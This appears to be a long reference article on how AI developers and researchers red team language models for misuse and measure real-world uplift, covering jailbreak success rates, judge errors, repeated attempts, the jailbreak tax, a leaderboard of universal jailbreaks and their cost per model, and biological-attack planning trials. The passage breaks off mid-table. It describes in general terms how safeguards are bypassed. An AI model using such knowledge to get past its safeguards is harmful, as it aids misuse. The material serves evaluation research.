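# Red teaming and real-world impact testing of AI misuse

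## What red teaming measures and what a study of consequences measures

Red teaming means testing a system by playing the adversary, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers red team large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly to find out whether a tester can get a model to give help that it should refuse. Researchers call an input that achieves this a jailbreak. In recent years they have also run experiments in which people attempt a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without a model's help. These experiments measure consequences, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Companies often publish both kinds of result in the same document, and the two are easy to confuse.

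In a hypothetical case, a man with no scientific training asks a chatbot how to make a toxin so he can poison people. The model refuses, but he rewords the request for an evening until it answers. A red team would count this as a successful attack and stop there, but much more would have to happen before anyone was harmed.

Before an AI's answer can lead to harm, it has to be correct. In the laboratory pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers with AI help received false details about their equipment, which confused them considerably. The user also has to understand the answer well enough to notice what is missing from it. He needs materials and the manual skill to use them. He then has to carry out the plan without giving up or making a serious mistake. Finally, the defences around him have to fail, including suppliers who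 check orders, police who receive a tip and doctors who recognise the symptoms. If each of these five conditions were met half the time, given that the earlier ones had been met, about one such answer in thirty would lead to harm. The figure of one half is arbitrary, and some kinds of misuse, such as a fraudulent email, involve far fewer steps.

The transcript of his evening also doesn't show whether he needed the chatbot, since he might have found the same information with a search engine.

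### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and identify weaknesses to fix. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency set up red units whose wider job included challenging assumptions widely shared within their organizations.

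Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. This includes many kinds of test. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how red teamers work inside organisations, lists tests for security holes, discriminatory decisions and harmful text. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's aim as imitating real attacks on the whole product, including the software around the model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming now looks only for faults in the model and has lost the older habit of asking how a plan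 could fail in the world.

Red teamers who study misuse mostly test safeguards, meaning anything that keeps a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could act on it. The reports also rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. Many exercises are private, and the only public record of them is a few lines in a company document.

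### Uplift and the baseline

Red teaming does not measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the AI than without it. The baseline is what the same people achieve with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without the AI. This lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the AI rather than to the people in each group.

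The word "uplift" implies an improvement, but a trial may find none, or may find that people did worse. Paskov, Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials, call the term a misnomer for this reason in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that organisations use it for different things. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserved it for help to bad actors, while OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the change in performance from one model version to the next. The researchers who ran the laboratory pilot also complained that uplift is "not well defined" until someone specifies who the actor is, what he wants and what resources he has.

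Paskov and colleagues found that trials use different baselines. Some allow the comparison group only a basic internet search, while others give it human experts or different software. Either can be right, depending on the question, but they produce different results for the same model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model.

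The choice of baseline matters most where AI has become one of the ordinary tools. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose five models appear one after another, and each raises a beginner's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before it. Each looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but the fifth adds ten points compared with a world without any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a model with others already available can be informative, but warns against making that comparison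 the basis for releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Three conditions and a ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that every uplift study should have at least three conditions:

- **Human alone.** People attempt the task with web search, documentation and other common resources.
- **AI alone.** The model attempts the same task by itself.
- **Human with AI.** People attempt the task with the model, through the interface they would have in real life.

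Comparing the human-alone and human-with-AI conditions gives the uplift, and the AI-alone condition helps explain it. If people score 20 out of 100 alone and 70 with the model, and the model also scores 70 alone, the participants may just be passing on its output. If the model scores 90 alone, they are not using its full capability, and practice might raise their scores. The AI-alone condition suits computer work better than work in a wet laboratory, where somebody has to handle the material.

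As the main measure Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a ratio:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The ratio is easy to explain, and because it has no units, researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used it in its studies.

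U, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, misleads when the baseline is close to zero. If 1 person in 1,000 succeeds at a task unaided and 5 in 1,000 succeed with AI, U is 5, but the AI adds only 4 successes per 1,000 people. If success on another task rises from 40% to 80%, U is only 2, but the AI adds 400 successes per 1,000. A limit on risk can avoid this problem if it is written as a difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

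A small denominator also makes the ratio unstable. If 3 of 50 people succeed with AI and 1 of 50 without, U is 3, but one more success by chance in the comparison group would halve it to 1.5. If nobody in that group succeeds, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a flag for a new capability, which should get the closest scrutiny. This is a sensible alarm, since a person can now do something they could not do before. But U is infinite whether one assisted beginner in a hundred succeeds or ninety do. And a group of 50 with no successes does not prove that the true rate is zero, because a rate of nearly 6% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

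High baselines cause a less obvious problem. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a baseline of 30% caps U at 3.3. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. No model could reach that value on a task that a quarter of people can already do. The laboratory pilot had a similar problem, because volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for improvement. Whatever the ratio, a reader also needs both success rates and the difference between them.

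Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to demand. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size, at the conventional significance level of 0.05, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level, 0.005, for new causal claims. This reduces false discoveries but makes a real effect easier to miss with the same number of participants. Avoiding missed effects seems more important when deciding whether to release a model that might help someone cause mass casualties. Under either standard, finding "no significant difference" in a small trial is weak evidence of safety.

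### Proxy tasks

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon or rob strangers, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. A participant might work with harmless biological material or attack a simulated network. Results from a proxy task may not carry over to the real one. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that if the tasks are unrealistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a study has to narrow a misuse scenario to one or a few pathways to measure anything. Finding no uplift on the pathways tested does not rule it out on others.

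The comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) suggests how much the choice of task matters (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In one study, novices, people with little or no training in the field, did biology tasks on a computer about four times as accurately with AI as without it. The paper also reports a modest benefit at intermediate steps in a wet-laboratory trial with models from mid-2025.

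The participants are stand-ins as well. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or colleagues, whose motives and skills differ from an attacker's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people of concern. Participants' familiarity with AI also affects the results. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a person who had never used a chatbot to show little uplift, but to do better after six months of practice. A trial result can therefore go out of date even if the model does not change.

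Vaccaro and colleagues propose choosing proxies more systematically. They would describe each task with 18 numbers, for features such as complexity, the expertise required and how easily others could detect the work, and calculate how similar the proxy is to the harmful task. In their worked example, designing a protocol to make a harmless protein stands in for planning to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and hostile uses. The similarity is 0.78, which a formula converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

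The paper makes clear that these numbers are placeholders, and they should not reassure anyone yet. With the same illustrative settings, a proxy with no similarity to its target would still get a 68% chance. Validity also requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. The more fundamental problem is that checking a proxy requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody can do for the tasks that matter most. Researchers can test whether one safe task predicts another and then extrapolate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reading any single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. That seems right, though a company deciding whether to release a model will usually need a broader conclusion.

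### A simple model of added harm

The following model is this reference's own simplification. It shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together:

added successful attacks = N × a × (p1 − p0)

N is the number of attempts, a is the chance that the user gets help past the safeguards, p1 is the chance of success with that help, and p0 is the chance of success without it. Without the AI, an attempt succeeds with probability p0. With the AI, a fraction a of attempts get help and succeed with probability p1, while the rest still succeed with probability p0. The difference is a × (p1 − p0) per attempt. The formula also multiplies by severity, because otherwise ten added card frauds would count the same as ten added epidemics.

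Consider two models and 1,000 attempts with each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting help past the safeguards (a) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Gain in the chance of success (p1 − p0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Added successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | 0 | 10 |

Model A complies 80% of the time, but its answers are no more useful than a search engine's, so it adds no successful attacks. Model B complies only 5% of the time but adds ten. Ranked only by how often testers got through, A would look sixteen times worse. Safeguards matter for B in particular. If a jailbreak that always works became public, a would rise to 1 and B would add 200 successful attacks, while A would still add none.

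Red teaming provides evidence about a, and trials provide evidence about p1 − p0, but neither establishes the value for real users, because testers differ from them in skill and persistence. Researchers also make errors in scoring attack success.

The formula makes two assumptions that can easily be false. The first is that a blocked user falls back to p0. He might do worse if he lost time or had his account reported, or slightly better if a partial answer gave him a hint. The second is that no other model would have helped him. If a rival product gives the same help freely, users B refuses can go there, so B's contribution shrinks while the total danger from AI stays the same. Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies, which let them relax their protections when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI objects that a company can easily misjudge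 a competitor's model, and that standards across the industry could erode as each firm responds to the last.

Two further assumptions are less obvious. The first is that N stays fixed, although an easy tool might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. The second is that users who get past the safeguards gain as much from the help as everyone else would, although they may be more capable and need it less.

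Published models are more detailed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of the attack and the damage per successful attack. They estimate the risk without AI first, and they ask experts for ranges instead of single values. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model safeguards as slowing users down instead of either blocking them or failing. A red team records how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer adds that delay to the time an attack would need, reasoning that many people will not spend that long. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and that caution applies even more to the simpler formula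 here.

### What red teaming does well

Red teaming is still useful because it can start before release, when a developer can still change the model or hold it back, and because the flaws it finds are often specific enough to fix. Clymer and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which the developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for the model and its filters, and updates both every 24 hours. The testing continues after release because many more users will then be looking for ways around the safeguards.

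Trials are slow by comparison. A large one can take months to plan, run and analyse, and repeating it on a newer model means recruiting new participants. The model can also change during the work. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed a publicly available model starting to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. Researchers hope to predict uplift from benchmarks, which are cheaper to run, but developers will often have to guess the value of p1 − p0 on the day they release a new model. They can still reduce the expected harm by reducing a, provided that somebody repairs the faults the red team finds. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming is merely a performance without a process for tracking those faults and checking the repairs.

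## Jailbreak tests and the attack success rate

Red teamers usually summarise a jailbreak test as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests, or of attempts at them, that a judge scores as answered. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 used an ASR. In the formula for added harm, *a* is the chance that a user gets help despite the safeguards, and the ASR is the main evidence about it.

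To run a jailbreak test, testers choose a set of harmful requests and apply one or more jailbreaks to each. They send the altered requests to the model and collect its answers. A judge then marks each answer as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, another AI model, or a program that looks for refusal phrases. The testers then combine the marks into a percentage.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these percentages often cannot support the conclusions people draw from them, such as that one model is safer than another. They argue that jailbreak studies often make the same mistake as a medical study that calls a new treatment better because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one. A comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each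 test is valid, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure.

### Choosing the requests

A model does nothing wrong by answering a harmless request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another team's large comparison of jailbreaks, which used 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. When that team sent the requests without a jailbreak, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them. In some categories, including adult content, they answered between 80% and 94%.

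Either the models had very poor safeguards or many of the requests were not harmful. The requests suggest the second explanation. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. The original team also reported a success rate above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of the 10 requests in that category. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

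A request can also be plainly harmful and still reveal little about risk. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that an attacker could complete most of the tasks in existing safety tests with a web search or an open-weight model that does not refuse. If so, a model that answers gives him nothing new, and a model that refuses takes nothing away from him. They propose measuring a difference instead:

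misuse uplift = (share of harmful tasks completed by attacking the strong model) − (share completed by a weak model that does not refuse)

Suppose a jailbroken model completes 90 of 100 tasks correctly and a free, unguarded model completes 85. The attack success rate is 90%, but the uplift over the free model is only five percentage points. That uplift will shrink whenever someone releases a better open model, so a fixed set of requests becomes less informative over time. Uplift measured this way also compares only the models, not whether a person could use their answers.

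The questions in tests of dangerous knowledge can be hard, but most only border on misuse, so models rarely refuse them. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set without refusing. Scores on such a set measure a model's knowledge but reveal almost nothing about its safeguards. To study both at once, researchers need tasks that weak models get wrong and models with safeguards refuse, but that a strong model could complete if it didn't refuse.

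### Instructing the attackers

Red teamers also need instructions on what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words. Some defined harm category by category, while others never explained what counted as harm. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

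To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises with human testers. They had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to the mind) and at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker used each set to write 100 attacks, and the researchers tried all of these on five open-weight models. They obtained 20,812 usable answers, with these success rates:

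| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower type within it | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The evidence is strongest for the first three rows, because the researchers set the level of detail themselves. They did not control length, examples or definitions. Whether a set of instructions contained examples depended on which of the five originals it came from, so another difference between the originals could explain the gap.

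Most of these pooled figures differ by a few percentage points, so Feffer and colleagues' statement that instructions can "dramatically affect" outcomes seems too strong for them. Some gaps within individual models were larger. On GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broadest instructions to about 5% with more specific ones, apparently because naming a severe harm triggered refusals. The kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of model, which shifted them by 1.31.

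A report that lists few problems in some area may therefore reflect narrow instructions to the attackers as much as good safeguards. Readers cannot tell which unless the testers publish those instructions. The attackers in the experiment were AI systems, though, and people might respond differently to the same wording.

### Judging the answers

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so testers usually rely on an automated judge. It can make two kinds of error. It may miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors feed into the average result:

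measured rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 5% of its answers, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. The measured rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235, or 23.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 235, but only 45 of these are harmful. The other 190 come from the 950 harmless answers, so false positives greatly inflate the measured rate when true successes are rare.

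Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem, because the judge can err differently on each one. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But its errors tend to go in different directions, so one model scores 60% and the other 46%. In practice, another research team noticed that their judges frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful help, which rarely happened with other models. Testers who know both error rates for a model can correct for them by solving the equation for the true rate, but studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

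The calculation also assumes agreement on what counts as a harmful answer. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or relied on the judging model to classify answers as harmful.

Wan and colleagues then gave the same answers to eight automated judges taken from these papers. For one attack, one of the researchers had also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, two small models made by Meta. By her labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges agreed on most answers because the attack usually failed, and all eight marked 918 answers as failures. They split on 112 answers, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes.

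The choice of judge could even reverse which model had the higher rate. OpenAI's moderation tool put Llama 3's rate at 7.7% and Llama 2's at 3.5%. A classifier from HarmBench, a popular set of safety tests, put them at 1.9% and 4.4%, although the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the researcher did not count, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Confusion is the Final Barrier* that AI judges tend to base their decisions on toxic language, and that models' jailbreak success rates did not match how much harmful knowledge the models had.

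Other disagreements come from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could hurt anyone, but their own labels mixed the two. For fake news they required a plausible harmful consequence, while for weapons and hacking they counted an answer that supplied steps even if the steps would not work.

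The scoring cutoff also affects the attack success rate. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when a 3 or higher counted as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did. The study used old, small models and a single human annotator, so its exact figures probably don't apply to current systems. The recommendation to state the criterion and check the judge against a labelled sample still seems sound.

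### Counting repeated attempts

Models can give different answers to the same request, so testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If each jailbreak attempt on a model independently has a 5% chance of working, a study that counts single attempts would report an attack success rate of 5%, while a study of the same model that counts a request as answered if any of 50 attempts works would report about 92%.

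The 5% here has to be each request's chance of success on a single attempt. If 5 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 95 never do, the single-attempt rate is 5%, but the rate after 50 attempts at each request is still 5%. Readers therefore cannot convert between single-attempt and multiple-attempt rates without knowing how success varies between requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods had given one method many more attempts than the other. For the method with an 89% success rate, the testers had collected 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the best one, while for the method with a 31% success rate they had collected a single answer. With 392 independent attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

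They also sent each of the 160 requests, many of them harmless, 50 times to Llama 2 without alteration. In the original study, a single attempt had a success rate of 31%. Over 50 attempts the rate was 83%, not far below the 88% that the original study reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, which also had about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of a complicated jailbreak may come from repetition.

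Judge errors build up in the same way. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. If those errors were independent, the judge would flag at least one of 50 answers to the same request 64% of the time, so the model would appear to fail on most requests.

Counting repeated attempts can still be reasonable, because real attackers can try again. A realistic limit on attempts would depend on how soon the company notices the attackers and closes their accounts. An attacker also has to work out which of 50 answers to trust. The judge does this in the test, but a novice may be unable to.

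### Whether a successful answer is useful

StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, scored the quality of jailbroken answers by how specific and convincing they were. It showed that many published jailbreaks produced answers that looked compliant but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary questions. Jailbreaks also lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge exam. However, the benchmark relied on an AI judge, which might be unable to determine whether a technical answer was correct.

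Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to avoid that problem. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, for example by training a model to decline all mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

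The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse. If the original accuracy was 80% and the jailbroken model gets 60% right, the tax is 25%. The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refused, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the success of the attack.

Across eight jailbreaks, the jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. A high success rate did not guarantee correct answers. Two of the attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of a set of mathematics problems reworded to sound criminal, but accuracy in that experiment fell by as much as 26%. One jailbroken model showed detailed working for a problem about shipments but arrived at 7 kilograms when the answer was 20. For most attacks, the tax was similarly high on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

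Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Security Leaderboard* that, according to recent research, the tax "disappears as model capabilities increase". If so, developers can't rely on it as a second layer of protection, as they might have hoped. The paper cited for this claim, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports less sweeping results.

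Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions mainly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking for an answer and reported the best, so their results describe a persistent user better than a casual one. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort before answering.

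The loss therefore became much smaller but did not disappear. For Opus 4.6, it ranged from about zero to 25%, depending on the question set. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even on a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse. These exceptions matter because a serious plan to cause harm would probably involve more reasoning than recall of isolated facts.

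An average over 28 jailbreaks can also mislead in the other direction, because most of them did not get past Anthropic's current filters but the strongest one did. On the three models with those filters, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests through, and each model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. The word "disappears" is therefore nearly right for the strongest attack on these questions, but too strong as a general rule.

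The study covers one company's models and uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous ones, so the loss of capability on dangerous requests could differ. The results support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a safety argument should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. However, a model that keeps all its knowledge may still be of little help to someone who can't apply it, and neither study of the jailbreak tax tested that.

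### What the AI Security Leaderboard measures

The leaderboard, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, avoids some of the problems in older jailbreak tests. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 requests, divided equally between chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Outside experts reviewed half of them to check that they were technically sensible and hard to pass off as innocent. The testers then assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from published and in-house components, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red teamer.

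Timm and colleagues first tested every jailbreak on eight requests in each domain. If a jailbreak worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on the full set of 72. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain. Retesting on more requests makes a jailbreak less likely to qualify by luck.

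The models differed greatly:

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

A model's total can also hide differences between domains. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

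Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels for 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If these error rates applied equally to every jailbreak, a jailbreak with a measured success rate of 75% would have a true rate of about 98%. This figure is only an illustration, because the labelled sample was partly balanced by design and errors probably vary between jailbreaks. But the calculation suggests the leaderboard undercounts successful jailbreaks, as its makers acknowledge.

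The zeros don't prove security either, because the testers left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which cost too much to run at this scale. The jailbreak that got past Anthropic's filters in Zhu and colleagues' study was an attack of this kind. That study used older Claude models, so it doesn't show that the same attack would work on Fable 5, but the leaderboard results don't rule that out.

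Timm and colleagues say they did not directly assess the accuracy of the answers or the final uplift. Red teamers without expertise in weapons labelled the answers. For technical requests, they looked for enough detail that an expert could check the answer, so a precise but wrong answer could count as a success.

The results are also a limited measure of uplift because of how the testers decided what a harmful answer should contain. They collected answers to each request from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and extracted the harmful content. The judge then checked how much of this content the tested model had supplied. An attacker could in principle have obtained the same content from the open-weight model. The leaderboard therefore shows which companies' safeguards fail, but a failure may not give the attacker anything new. The leaderboard's makers plan to assess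 capability more in later versions.

### Why the difficulty of a bypass still matters

A defender of jailbreak tests could accept all these criticisms and reply that nobody can use a guarded model for something it refuses without first bypassing its safeguards. Making bypasses harder should therefore reduce misuse through the model, even if nobody knows how much harm that misuse would have caused.

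For this purpose, the cost of finding a bypass is more informative than a success rate. Timm and colleagues estimate that this cost varies more than a hundredfold between models. Almost anyone could afford $58, but a bill of several thousand dollars might deter someone acting on impulse. The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The cost also applies only to the first discovery. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, others can copy it for nothing until the company blocks it.

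Testers may not need an attack success rate if they only want to find and fix weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from most of their criticism, because a single confirmed example is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

The defender's argument applies to one model at a time, and Timm and colleagues warn that a terrorist refused by one model could look for another that will help. The argument also does not cover misuse made up of requests that no model would refuse, and many steps in a fraud may be requests of this kind.

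## Biological attack plans and laboratory questions answered on paper

None of these jailbreak tests involves a person trying to use the answers. For biological weapons, researchers have mostly tested this with written tasks. They give some volunteers a model and the rest only the internet, and ask everyone to plan an attack or answer hard laboratory questions. Specialists grade the plans, or the researchers mark the answers against a key. The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of uplift, but only for work that a person can do at a desk.

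### Two studies from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes its RAND study as red teaming, but the study had a control group, which most red teaming lacks. It used four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Three teams of three researchers worked on each scenario. The control team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

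Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure combined the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is weak in either biology or operations. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave its plan a viability of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

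| Access | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study had only twelve teams and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Based on the teams' scores, the 95% interval for the effect of having a model runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

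Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added two teams that had models but little experience with either biology or AI, and these teams' plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third added team, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score, 5.24. However, only four experts graded that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's chat logs also showed that its success in biology came mainly from reading academic papers.

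Refusals make the result harder to interpret. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it complained that they had to go back to ordinary web searches. Model B was more forthcoming, but its users lost time checking its answers and getting around its safeguards. In the formula for added harm, the study measured *a* and p1 − p0 together. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities. The comparison between teams supports only the narrower claim that people using 2023 models with safeguards did not write noticeably better plans than people without a model, and nobody in either group wrote a satisfactory one.

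OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts in that half got a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students got the standard one.

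Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so participants could not combine the answers into a working method. Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| | Experts | Students |
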